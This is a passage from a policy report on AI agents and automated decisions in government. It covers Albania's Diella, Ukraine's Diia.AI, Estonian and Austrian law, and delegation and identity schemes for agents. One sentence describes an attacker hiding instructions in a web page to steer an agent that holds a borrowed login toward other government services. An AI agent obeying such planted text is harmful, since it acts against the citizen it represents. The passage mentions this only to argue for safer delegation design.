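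These are still allegations. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that the director and deputy director faced charges but that prosecutors had indicted nobody. A court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested, according to Tirana Times. In July and August, police arrested the two businessmen whom prosecutors consider the central figures. The High Court has since released the former director from house arrest. She now has to report to the judicial police twice a month and can't leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026) confirms that she was still reporting on 17 November.

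Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the assistant, but it is a useful test of the anti-corruption argument. If the allegations are true, the decisive acts took place before the evaluation or outside it, so an AI evaluator could have ranked every remaining bid correctly and still picked the company the group wanted. The automated handling of complaints might even have helped the group, because a system that unfreezes a tender when a complaint ends can't detect that someone withdrew the complaint under threat. Software that compares prices across many tenders, or flags rivals that repeatedly withdraw, would have had a better chance of catching the scheme.

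The case also shows why it is a problem that AKSHI runs the portal, developed the assistant and buys much of the technology. If AKSHI kept the only record of what the assistant did, investigators would depend on the agency they were investigating. In Estonia, both parties to an X-Road exchange keep their own logs, so one of them can't change the record unnoticed. Albania could get some of that protection by sending a copy of the assistant's logs to an independent auditor, and by letting a body other than AKSHI test the procurement system before it is used.

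### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine's digital ministry released a public test version of Diia.AI in September 2025, the same month Albania added Diella to its cabinet. Diia.AI answers questions about public services on the Diia portal. The first service it could complete was providing an income certificate, which people need for things like loans and benefit claims.

The user logs in to the portal with a bank identity or an electronic signature. This proves who she is, so the assistant never has to work that out from the conversation. She writes in the chat that she needs the certificate, and the assistant prepares the request, so she doesn't have to find the right page or fill in the form. The portal then gets the figures from the tax service's register and puts the finished certificate in her account.

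Albania's sealed documents come from the same kind of process, in which the assistant helps someone obtain data that a register already holds about her. Issuing the certificate changes no tax record, and if the assistant requests the wrong year, she can order another one. Sending it to the wrong person would be worse, but the portal can prevent this by letting a logged-in user request only her own data. Ukraine could add many more such certificates at little extra risk. An assistant that changed an address or claimed a benefit would need a further check that the user intended what it was about to submit.

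The ministry does not appear to have published how many income certificates people have obtained through the chat, or how often the assistant misunderstood their requests. So neither country's figures show which assistant works better. A useful comparison would need, for each service, the number of requests started, completed without help, corrected afterwards and passed to an official.

Ukraine runs tenders through a separate system, Prozorro, which publishes procurement data through an open API. Journalists and civil society groups can search this data for suspicious patterns with their own software, including AI, but they have no power over who wins. If their software wrongly flags an honest contract, someone spends a few hours checking it, whereas an honest company may lose the contract if an evaluator built into the tender system makes the same mistake.

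## Deciding which official decisions may be automated

Even when software can access a register, the law may require an official to make the decision. This requirement restricts the authority's own software more than a citizen's agent. When Marta's agent files her address notice, it acts for her. If the authority then accepts the notice into the population register without a clerk reviewing it, it has decided her case automatically and needs legal grounds for doing so.

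### The forest permits

Estonia's Environmental Board issues tens of thousands of forest-cutting permits a year. It used an automated "expert system" that could issue a permit within seconds of receiving the application. In the Päraküla case, the Supreme Court declared some of these permits unlawful. Pilving, who heads the court's administrative chamber, explains why in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*.

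The forest lay in a green network, a set of connected natural areas that spatial plans protect. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting this network, which left the Board with wide discretion. An official might have asked how much felling the area could take before it stopped connecting other natural areas. But nobody had programmed the system to consider the network, so it handled these applications like any others.

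The court held that a decision made by an algorithm, like one made by an official, is an administrative act, meaning a binding decision in an individual case. The general principles of administrative procedure therefore apply to it, and the system's data must be correct, up to date and lawful. The court held that an authority may automate standard decisions, even where it has discretion, but a human official must decide complex or atypical cases.

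That line is hard to draw in advance. The Board's system processed the permits as standard because none of its rules marked them as anything else. The missing municipal conditions made this worse, since a program easily treats a missing restriction as permission, while for the Board the gap meant that somebody had to think about the case.

A right to object wouldn't have reliably caught the mistake. The forest owner had the permit and no reason to complain, and people who cared about the green network might not have heard about the permit until the felling began.

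Software can also stop an application before anyone decides it. Pilving describes a Mr Tammer, who tried to renew his weapons permit through the police portal. Long waiting lists kept him from getting the required psychiatrist's certificate in time, and the portal refused an application without it. The Supreme Court excused his late application because Estonian authorities must accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them. The majority didn't consider the portal's design unlawful, but a dissenting opinion argued that portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.

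An agent would have got no further than Tammer did. Someone who can't fill in a mandatory field may be unable to submit the form, and so never receives a decision he can challenge. An authority that builds an interface for agents should therefore accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them, instead of only returning an error message.

### Estonia's new rules

Estonian authorities were automating decisions in several fields before any general law set limits. One bill on the subject lapsed when the term of the parliament, the Riigikogu, ended. A later one, bill 866, adds § 7¹ to the Administrative Procedure Act. It passed on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions (Riigikogu, *Protokoll nr 110*, 2026). The Riigikogu's English summary describes the aim as a "clear and technology-neutral legal framework" for decisions made without direct human intervention.

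The main rules in the draft, with the changes parliament's constitutional committee made to it, are these:

- An authority may issue a decision without an official's direct involvement. If the decision requires discretion, a separate law on that subject has to allow automation and set the procedure.
- The people concerned have a right to contact an official and be heard, and the authority must tell them so.
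- The authority must label the decision as automated, name the databases and information systems it used, and explain the criteria.
- Software may not reopen a closed case or decide a challenge.

The rule on discretion changed twice. The draft that the justice ministry sent out for comment let each authority choose what to automate. The bill that reached the committee required a special law wherever a decision involved discretion or an undefined legal term, such as "good reason" or "suitable housing". According to the minutes of its 4 June meeting (Riigikogu, 2026), the committee then removed the part about undefined terms. The ministry had argued that such terms always need interpretation and that the restriction would block automation even where it was feasible. The committee rejected, by six votes to one, a proposal from the party Isamaa to ban automation for both discretion and undefined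 terms.

Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, for example whether to charge a late taxpayer interest. An undefined term, such as a "good reason" for being late, is part of those conditions. Deciding whether it applies can take just as much judgement, yet § 7¹ doesn't require a special law before an authority automates that decision. The Act is stricter on discretion than the Päraküla judgment, so a system like the Environmental Board's would need its own legal basis for any permit that involves discretion, including standard permits.

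The committee also discussed whether every automated decision needs an electronic seal, like the one on e-Albania's certificates. Many decisions exist at first only as database entries. The ministry showed the committee a motor vehicle tax decision, which is valid once the database holds its content, addressee, date and payment deadlines. The system creates and seals a document only when someone downloads it, so the seal may show a later time than the decision. This could confuse someone who relies on the document after the law has changed.

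The Supreme Court's administrative chamber wanted the Act to require a seal on automated decisions. The ministry thought existing law was sufficient, and nobody had studied in detail what it would take to adapt the systems. The compromise requires a seal unless the authority is allowed to notify the person informally.

### Objections from the University of Tartu

Paloma Krõõt Tupay and Monika Mikiver, who teach law at the University of Tartu, criticised the consultation draft in Tartu Ülikool's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026). The draft applied the same general permission to software that formats a letter and to software that decides what the letter says. Estonia's constitution requires a legal basis for state power, and the law must be more precise the more a measure interferes with people's rights.

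SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from different authorities to find possible benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life. The law behind it gave the state very broad powers to link data, and people couldn't find out which risk indicators the system used.

The ministry defended automated discretion in the explanatory memorandum with the example of interest on late tax. Software can decide whether to charge it if it has the length of the delay, the taxpayer's history of late payment and the rest of the record. The ministry pointed out that officials make mistakes and sometimes give no reasons, so a good algorithm could raise the share of lawful decisions. A person could always ask for a human to check the result.

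The Tartu lawyers reply that an official works out which facts matter in each case, whereas a program applies what its designers thought would matter. Checking a decision only when someone asks also comes late, because the person must first understand the decision well enough to suspect a mistake. A mistake in the software also affects every similar case.

The ministry's example is persuasive for the ordinary late payer, whose history is in the tax authority's own records. It doesn't deal with the taxpayer who was in hospital, because no tax register records that. An automated error can also affect many people, although it can be easier to repair. Once an authority finds a faulty rule, it can look for everyone the rule affected, which is much harder when 50 officials have each made different mistakes. But the authority has to keep looking and tell people what happened, which Telangana did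 not do when it cancelled ration cards.

Parliament dealt with much of the constitutional objection by requiring a special law for discretionary decisions, but it left other points less settled. The draft allowed automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, if the person consented. The Tartu lawyers doubt that people can freely refuse consent to an authority they depend on. They also note that the State Liability Act refers to damage caused by a natural person, which is hard to apply when no official made the decision. They want the state to bear the whole risk where automation makes errors more likely, so that victims don't have to find out which programmer or dataset was at fault.

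### Austria's amendment

Austria's lower house, the National Council, voted on 23 September 2026 to amend the country's general law on administrative procedure. According to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a press release from parliament, the amendment provides a legal basis for chatbots that help people apply, for fully automated decisions, and for benefits the state pays without an application.

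The government gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples of decisions it would automate. Authorities must label these decisions as automated. If a person objects within two weeks, the automated decision lapses and a human official makes a new one. This remedy is stronger than a right to be heard because the person can get a human decision without proving that the software was wrong.

Deadlines this short suit people who have an agent to read their post and draft an objection. They also suit authorities that expect few objections, but objections may become more common. If German social courts are right that AI has already increased their caseload, a procedure that guarantees a human decision on request will need enough officials to make those decisions.

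Austria's existing automatic family allowance and automatic tax assessment for employees are the models for granting benefits without an application. A citizen's agent has nothing to file in these cases. But a family that the database misses receives no payment, and perhaps no decision that it could object to within two weeks, so it still needs a way to apply.

Opposition members found the limits too vague. The Green member Süleyman Zorba complained that the responsible authority, not parliament, would choose where to use automation, and that nobody had settled who is responsible for errors. He also objected that an authority may revoke a decision within two months if it suspects a fault in the automated process. That power helps correct mistakes, but it leaves subsidy recipients unsure for two months whether they can keep the money.

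Estonia's parliament has to approve the automation of discretionary decisions in advance, whereas Austria relies more on the person's power to cancel an automated decision afterwards. In the Päraküla case, the Estonian approach would probably have worked better, since the only person certain to have received the decision was pleased with it.

### What EU law requires

Both countries must also follow Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision.

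Authorities mostly rely on the last of these, and the law in question must contain suitable measures to protect the person. The regulation's preamble expects these measures to include specific information, contact with a human, a chance for the person to give their view, an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. The Tartu lawyers asked whether Estonia's right to contact an official makes clear enough that the official can review the decision. They also suspected that suitable safeguards should differ by field, because wrongly suspending a business licence does a different kind of harm from charging a wrong fee.

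Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, authorities may be tempted to add an official who approves whatever the software proposes. The decision may still fall under Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An official who signs a ranking without reading the files behind it would be in a similar position to that lender.

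Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that loses a licence can't rely on it. A neighbour whose view disappears because of someone else's felling permit probably can't either. National administrative law has to protect them, as it did in Päraküla.

The EU's AI Act also applies, but only to AI systems. Its definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which would exclude many of the systems that issue fines and tax notices today. The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. It sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that only performs a narrow preparatory task can fall outside this class, unless it profiles people.

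Before using a high-risk system, the authority needs to know that its provider has

- identified and reduced the risks, including discrimination and wrong decisions
- checked the quality of the data
- documented how the system works and made it keep logs
- designed it so that a human can understand, correct or override its results
- tested its accuracy and security.

When the Tartu lawyers wrote their opinion, these duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 22 or national administrative law, so an authority that automates benefit decisions in 2027 can still lose in court over a missing hearing or a wrong database.

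### A test for a particular decision

Anyone who has to approve such a project can ask four questions about the decision it would automate. These questions draw on the cases above and don't replace legal advice.

**Is the rule fixed?** The rule should require two officials with the same facts to reach the same result. If the law uses words such as "may" or "reasonable", somebody must write down how the software will apply them, and the authority's lawyers should approve that text. In Estonia, automating a discretionary decision also requires a special law.

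**Are the needed facts in a register?** The entry must be recent, concern the right person and match the legal definition of the fact. A database field with the right name doesn't guarantee this. Telangana's Samagra Vedika system had records of car owners but matched one of them to the wrong man.

**How does the system detect atypical cases?** Its designers can list warning signs, such as a protected area, two registers that disagree or an explanation added by the applicant. The system should pass any case with one of these signs to an official. The list will miss signs that nobody thought of, so officials should also check a random sample of the decisions that the system treated as ordinary. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. With 30,000 permits a year, almost 300 could still be wrong, and a rare kind of case may not appear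 in the sample at all.

The official who hears an objection needs time to review it, the case file and the power to change the result. Applicants are unlikely to object to a decision that benefits them, so if it comes at someone else's expense, the authority has to notify those other people or check more cases itself.

| Decision | Fixed rule? | Facts in a register? | Sign of an atypical case | Likely objector | Sensible arrangement |
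|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fee | Yes | Usually | Claim to an exemption | The payer | Automate |
| Family allowance without an application | Mostly | Birth and residence, yes | Parents living apart or abroad | A parent, if someone notices the missing payment | Automate payment and keep an application form |
| Interest on late tax | No, the authority has a choice | Payment dates, but not the reason for the delay | The taxpayer gives a reason | The taxpayer | Automate ordinary cases if a special law allows it |
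| Felling in a green network | No | The location, but not the protection it needs | Overlap with the planning map | Neighbours, perhaps too late | An official decides |
| Cancelling a ration card | Partly | Only through uncertain matching | Names or addresses that differ | The household, if notified | An official checks before the cancellation |

A project can fail the test for automating refusals and still pass it for approvals. For instance, software could grant a scholarship when an applicant clearly meets every condition and send all other applications to an official. The software would not refuse anyone by itself, but a wrong approval would still cost public money and, if the budget is fixed, may leave another student without a scholarship.

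An authority should set stricter requirements for automating a decision when a mistake would do more harm. It can accept a few wrong fees of €10, because they are easy to refund. If a family depends on a benefit for food, an official should confirm any refusal, even when the rule is fixed and the register is good.

### Whether these laws fit language models

The Estonian ministry's defence of automated discretion describes conventional software, which chooses among a limited number of options by its own logic, using considerations set in advance. A technology-neutral law also applies to language models, which calculate what text is likely to follow the text they have received and may give different answers to the same application.

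In Austria, the independent member Veit Dengler criticised the amendment for not distinguishing generative AI from other automation. Members of the governing parties replied, in effect, that nobody intends to leave decisions to AI. APA-OTS quotes no rule in the amendment that would prevent an authority from doing so, although the state secretary for digitalisation spoke of clear limits.

An authority can easily meet some of the requirements on paper, such as labeling a model's decision and naming the databases the model consulted. Explaining the criteria is much harder. A model can write a fluent statement of reasons, but that statement is also generated text and may not describe what produced the result. The authority could show a court its instructions to the model and still be unable to show why one applicant's letter met the standard and another's did not.

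Officials are inconsistent too, and courts don't expect two of them to use the same words. Variation in a model's decisions is therefore a weaker objection to automation where an official would also have some room for judgement. But an official can be questioned about a particular case and held to an earlier practice. A supplier's update to a model can change how an authority treats thousands of people, even though the law and the authority's instructions stay the same.

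An authority can reduce the variation by fixing the model's version and settings. It can also run each test case several times, with small changes in wording that shouldn't affect the answer, and send cases where the answer changes to an official. These measures make the output more predictable, but a model can still be consistently wrong, and the measures don't supply the missing reasons.

The Päraküla judgment may already point to a stricter rule. The Tartu lawyers cite it as a sign that important decisions made with complex technology, such as self-learning algorithms, may sometimes need their own legal authorisation even outside Article 22. Section 7¹ provides for such authorisation where there is discretion, but not where the law contains only an undefined term, such as "good reason". An authority may be most tempted to use a language model in the second case, because conventional software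 can't tell whether a letter describes a good reason.

Until legislators deal with this, an authority can avoid using the model to make the decision. The model could extract the address and end date from a tenancy agreement, the applicant could confirm both, and fixed rules could then determine the outcome. If the decision depends on whether an applicant's reason is good enough, an official should read the applicant's letter and judge the reason.

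## Proving whom an agent acts for

When Marta's agent sends her new address to the population register, the register must be able to check that the message comes from her agent and that she authorised the change. Otherwise anyone's software could change her registered address. Neither an API nor a law that lets agents file notices provides that check.

### Why a borrowed login is a poor solution

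The easiest way to let an agent act is to lend it the owner's session, or her phone and PIN. The authority doesn't have to build anything, and little can go wrong if Marta watches the screen and submits the notice herself.

Problems start when Marta stops watching the agent. The portal logs its actions as hers, so if it files a wrong address, she can't prove that she didn't do it herself. If she regrets a correct filing, she can blame the agent, and the authority can't disprove her claim. The authority also can't set stricter rules for software, such as a second confirmation before a large change, because it can't tell which sessions are run by software.

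The agent also gets all of Marta's rights when it needs only one. With Estonia's single sign-on, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page the agent reads could send the agent to any connected government service. To stop the agent, Marta has to end the session and, if the agent knows her PIN, change the PIN too.

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, people are expected to have sole control over their means of signing. But a signature an agent makes with Marta's PIN looks exactly like one she made herself, so the register would accept it even if she had never seen the document.

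*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard for passing on access rights, distinguishes impersonation, where the service can identify only the owner, from delegation, where it can also identify the party acting for the owner. An agent that uses its owner's login is impersonating the owner, even if the owner has agreed to it.

### Delegation step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending two existing login technologies so that users can delegate authority to agents. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar, and OpenID Connect lets one service confirm to another who has logged in. The proposal adds two tokens, or signed digital messages. One describes the agent, and the other records what the user has authorised it to do.

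For Marta's notice, a system of this kind could work as follows.

1. The agent gets an identity that others can check. Its software creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and registers the public key with a delegation service, together with the name of the company that runs the agent.
2. Marta logs in to the delegation service with her identity card or phone. The screen shows that the agent wants to submit one change of address to the population register in her name, by 30 June. She signs with her PIN. The signed delegation names her, the agent, the permitted action and the end date.
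3. When the agent is ready to file, the delegation service gives it an access token that only the population register accepts and that expires after ten minutes. The agent sends the notice with this token and signs the request with its private key. The register checks who issued the token, whether it is still valid, whether the key belongs to the agent it names, and whether Marta's delegation covers a change of address.
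4. The register enters the new address. Its log records that this agent submitted the notice for Marta, and under which delegation.
5. Marta can revoke the delegation at any time. The delegation service then issues no more tokens and reports the existing one as invalid to any register that asks.

How much to put into the delegation is a separate decision. But several other details affect whether these steps protect anyone.

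Suppliers update their models often, so somebody has to decide whether an updated agent still counts as the same agent. If every update created a new agent, Marta would have to sign again every few weeks and would soon stop reading what she signed. But the agent she authorised in March could behave quite differently in May if updates never required a new signature. A workable compromise is to tie the agent's identity to its operator and the installed software, and to record the model version in the log.

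The agent's signature in step 3 protects against token theft. Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it. If the token is tied to the agent's key, a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Revocation can also take longer than the owner expects. A register that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept the token for up to ten minutes after Marta has revoked the delegation. An agent that files one application a second could submit 600 in that time. The register can avoid this delay by checking every request with the delegation service, but then it can't accept any filings from agents while that service is down. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for an address notice, but for payments the register or bank should check each time.

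A delegation can't give an agent more rights than its owner has. Suppose a company director lets an agent file changes to the business register and then resigns. Her signature is still genuine and the delegation hasn't expired, but she can no longer act for the company, so her agent can't either. The service therefore has to check both the director's authority and the agent's when the agent acts.

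Before an authority opens a service to agents, it can try to get the following requests accepted:

- a genuine delegation that a different agent presents
- a delegation for another register
- an expired or revoked delegation
- an action that the delegation doesn't cover
- a delegation from someone who has since lost the right to act

The service should refuse every invalid request and log each attempt. A supplier's demonstration usually shows a valid request going through, which is little evidence that an invalid one would fail.

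### What current standards cover

Most of the technical parts already exist. OAuth has standard ways to issue a limited token, tie it to a key, revoke it and check whether it is still valid. The token exchange standard adds a field that names the agent separately from the owner. MCP also uses OAuth for authorisation. Its rules forbid a server from passing the token it received on to another system, so an MCP server in front of the population register would need its own token for the register. MCP can therefore work with a delegation system, but it doesn't replace one.

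The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect. Its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds that existing standards work reasonably well for an agent that uses one organisation's tools, but less well when an agent works across organisations, runs for a long time without its owner's involvement, or passes tasks to other agents.

Public services tend to be the harder case. Marta's agent may come from an American company, the delegation service from one Estonian authority and the register from another. The company and the two authorities have to agree whose signatures to accept. They also need a shared definition of each permission, and no international standard will settle whether "change of address" in Estonia includes changing the registered address of Marta's children.

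Marta's agent might pass the paperwork to a specialised agent. A token can list every agent in such a chain, but under the token exchange standard, the service must base its decision only on the owner's rights and the agent now making the request. The earlier agents are listed only for information. The delegation service should therefore ensure that no agent can pass on more rights than it has. Marta should also be able to forbid passing tasks on altogether.

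CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU should start work on a dedicated digital identity infrastructure for AI agents. It points out that European rules assume only humans and legally constituted organisations take part in the digital environment. Under eIDAS, for example, a natural person signs and a legal person, such as a company, applies an electronic seal, but Marta's agent is neither a natural nor a legal person.

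That doesn't require an entirely new infrastructure. Under the present rules, Marta can sign a delegation as a natural person, and the agent can then use ordinary technical keys. New law is needed mainly where the action itself requires a signature and the state wants to let an agent complete it alone. For everything else, a new European system could delay work that authorities can already do with existing standards.

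### Estonia announces an identity for agents

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced in a post that Estonia would be the first country to create "a digital identity for AI agents", which he also called an AI personal identification code. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reproduces the post. The proposal came from the advisory board of Eesti.ai, the government's AI programme.

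The Estonian Government's announcement, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), says the new identity is needed because people and organisations shouldn't have to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data. The identity would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within defined limits, in a way that others could verify and audit.

Much of the attention went to the word "identity". Ilves complains about a Bloomberg headline saying Estonia would grant bots "legal rights", and about a former Estonian minister who wrote of the "first official non-human member of society". In his view, the plan only extended to agents the arrangements Estonia already had for identity and delegated authority.

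Those arrangements include Pääsuke, the state's service for managing who may represent whom. According to a legal opinion published by the Information System Authority (RIA, 2026), authorities and other bodies with public duties supply Pääsuke with data about mandates. Connected authorities and companies use this data in their own systems to let people act under those mandates. An accountant, for instance, can act for a client in a connected service without the client's login.

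Ilves is right that much of the system exists, since a mandate already names one party who acts for another, but it lacks a way for agents to log in, which is a large gap. The opinion defines the end user as a natural person or, in the present version of Pääsuke, also a legal person. An accountant who receives a mandate logs in with her own identity card. An agent has no card, so Estonia would have to decide how it logs in before Pääsuke could treat it as a representative.

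### From an identity to a code

Liina Vahtras, who had previously run Estonia's e-Residency programme, led the next stage as minister of economic affairs and industry. In September she published an opinion article on how a register of agents could work. *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) asks who authorised an agent, where its authority ends and who is responsible for what it does.

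Werbach's *Agents, Inc* makes a legal case for registering agents. Agents can sign contracts and move money, but the law can't deal with the results unless someone can identify the responsible party, trace the cause of any harm and establish who authorized the agent. Cases involving money or serious risk also require funds and a procedure for settling disputes. A register can help identify the responsible party and who authorized the agent. It doesn't show why an agent made a mistake, and it doesn't provide compensation unless registration also requires insurance or a deposit.

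The Estonian ministry circulated its draft in October and gave others 12 days to comment, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had criticised the draft by 19 October, but the other ministries had stayed silent. Twelve days is very little time to review a proposal that affects how every public service recognises its users.

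Under the draft, a person could register an additional code for an agent. A shared register would link the code to the person, so an authority could look up whom the agent acts for. The first plan had let both individuals and companies register several agents each. By late October the ministry had narrowed this to one agent per individual, and the government would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises an article by the public broadcaster ERR.

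The narrower version is a reasonable trial, because a mistake would affect one person's affairs and not a company's payroll. But it leaves out the most likely users, companies, which file returns every month and already let software send data to the tax board. Marta changes her address only every few years. She also could register only one agent, even if she used one for tax and another for permits. If both used the same code, a register couldn't tell them apart, and she couldn't withdraw the code from one without stopping the other.

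The description of the codes also changed. In June the prime minister promised agents a digital identity. In October Vahtras said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines that act in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own.

The two statements conflict less if "identity" in June meant only a technical label. Nobody in the government had proposed legal personhood, and Vahtras's wording avoids the misunderstanding that annoyed Ilves. But delegation needs a technical identity for the agent, because without one a service can't verify that the software making the request is the software Marta authorised. A code that means only "a machine is acting for Marta" would do less than was promised in June.

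Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique code that links them to software acting for them (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). The stated purpose is to show clearly whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to make sure that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt. The Riigikogu must still pass the bill in three readings before it becomes law.

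A code can serve the first purpose only for agents that present it. If Marta keeps lending her session to an agent, the portal will keep recording her as the person who acted, even if she has registered a code. She needs a reason to use the code, such as access to an API that is faster and safer than the website. Authorities could also try to detect and block undeclared agents, but that would affect people who depend on screen readers and similar software.

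### Cybernetica's objection

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory, badly prepared and potentially dangerous if adopted unchanged. It advised the other ministries not to approve the draft, and none had by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved it.

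Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registration alone wouldn't make an agent secure. In his view, an agent must also prove its identity as reliably as a person does with an identity card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, and have an equally strong means of signing. If an agent had weaker security and its owner gave it broad authority, overall security could fall.

Marta's Estonian personal code identifies her, but anyone who knows it can type it into a form. She proves that she is present with the keys in her identity card and the PIN that unlocks them. A code for her agent would likewise identify the agent without proving that a message came from it. An attacker who learned the code could impersonate the agent, unless the agent also had a key that the service could check.

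Even a key would not fully resolve Ansper's concern. To act as Marta now, an attacker must get her card or phone and her PIN, or trick her into using them. Once her agent has a credential that works without her, the attacker can target the agent instead. The company that runs the agent may hold keys for thousands of people on its servers. If each key carries broad authority, breaking into that company would be more rewarding than stealing one person's card.

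| | Borrowed login | Registered code with no key | Signed delegation and an agent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the service see that software is acting? | No | Only if the agent presents the code | Yes, if the agent uses its own key |
| Can it check that this is the right agent? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it check what the owner allowed? | No | Only if the register lists it | Yes |
| How does the owner stop the agent? | Ends the session and perhaps changes the PIN | Removes the code | Revokes the delegation |

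Vahtras argues that the state should regulate agents now because people already take risks by letting them read email, check bank balances and buy flights, sometimes giving them credit card details. Her argument is fair, because the alternative to a registered agent is often one with a borrowed login and no limits. The restriction to one agent per person also reduces the damage an early mistake could do.

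Neither argument covers how a registered agent would authenticate itself or sign. Daily Baltic reports no answer from the minister on this, and she said the codes create no separate identity, which makes it less clear what the agent would authenticate as. If a service treats the code as a label and still requires Marta to sign each change herself, the code adds little risk or benefit. Ansper's warning applies in full if the service accepts the code as sufficient authority.

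His standard may be too high for some tasks. An agent that can only read Marta's current address doesn't need security equal to an identity card, provided the service enforces that limit. A weak credential becomes dangerous when it gives access to a lot, or when nobody can revoke it quickly. The bill's supporters and Cybernetica could probably agree on a first version that gives each agent its own key and read-only rights. Releasing it would also show how many people want this kind of access.

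### Reason Reserve and the services that have to check

A delegation helps only if the tax board, the population register and the local council can all verify it. Reason Reserve (Aruait in Estonian), a project the Estonian Information System Authority is running until April 2028, aims to make this possible. It deals mainly with the institution that receives an agent's request, while the government's identity initiative deals with how a person or business gives the agent authority.

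The project will define how a service establishes whom an agent represents and what the agent may do. It will work out what services need to know about agents and the people or organisations responsible for them, and whether existing systems can supply this information. It will also assess current standards and write further requirements where they fall short. Finally, it will test a complete service, including the points at which a person has to approve or sign.

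Some of its principles match the steps above. An agent should have only the rights its task requires, withdrawing a permission must prevent further actions, and others must be able to establish afterwards what the agent did and under which authority. The Authority has left the architecture open until it has done the analysis and testing. As of 21 October it hadn't yet confirmed a date for its consultation with suppliers.

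Reason Reserve finishes almost a year and a half after the cabinet approved the bill, so Estonians could register agents long before services have a common way to check what those agents may do. Each service might then invent its own check, or treat the code as stronger proof than it is. The government could avoid this by passing the law but opening registration only for services that have passed the project's tests. India's payment authority has run into a similar problem, and its plan to register agents is on hold over liability and user protection.

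The Authority also wants to avoid depending on foreign proprietary systems or ending up with separate systems that don't work together. Both are real risks, but Estonia can't remove them by itself. Many people will use an agent from a large foreign company, and Estonia's chosen method will work for them only if that company supports it. The company is more likely to support a method that follows OAuth and related standards than one used only in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people. The state can follow these standards and still control who may issue delegations and which actions they cover.

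### When the cryptography itself fails

All these checks rely on digital signatures. Marta's card signs her delegation with a private key, and the register checks the signature with the matching public key. This works because nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in any realistic amount of time. An attacker who found a shortcut could sign a delegation in Marta's name, and the register would accept it. The signatures on X-Road messages and time stamps depend on the same kind of assumption.

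A powerful enough quantum computer could find such a shortcut for today's most widely used signature methods. Cryptographers designed the newer American post-quantum standards to resist attacks from such a computer.

An authority can prepare for a change of algorithm by listing every place where its systems create or check a signature, which algorithm each one uses, and who can replace it. A delegation service built now should be able to accept two algorithms at once, so that owners and registers can switch at different times. A log entry from 2026 may be needed as evidence in court in 2033, and if its signature algorithm has failed by then, anyone could have forged the signature. Adding a new time stamp with a stronger algorithm before the old algorithm fails preserves the entry's value as evidence.

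Estonia had to replace keys quickly in 2017, when researchers found that the chips in about 750,000 of its identity cards generated keys in a way that could let an attacker calculate the private key. The state suspended the cards' certificates and had people install new ones, which many did from home. An agent's key is easier to replace because it needs no card, but the owner then has to renew every delegation that names the old key, and should sign the new delegations with a credential that still works.

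## Setting limits on what an agent may read, do and sign

A valid delegation proves that Marta authorised her agent, but the register also has to check what she authorised it to do. The scope is the part of the delegation that lists the data and actions it covers, with any limits on amount, time or number. If the scope is only "handle my move", the agent has to decide what that includes.

### Writing a scope

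The easiest way to set an agent's scope is to start with the task and add permissions one at a time. If the agent can register the move without a permission, that permission doesn't belong in the scope. Starting with every permission the service offers and cutting back usually leaves some that the task doesn't need.

GovStack's *The Governance Model* requires a delegation to name the owner, the agent, the specific permissions and the period. Permission to submit address notices until 30 June would still allow a hundred of them, so the scope also needs caps. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, adds explicit prohibitions and the conditions under which an agent must hand over to a person. It also distinguishes authority to represent someone from authority to make binding commitments. In Marta's case, the first covers submitting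 the notice and the second covers signing it.

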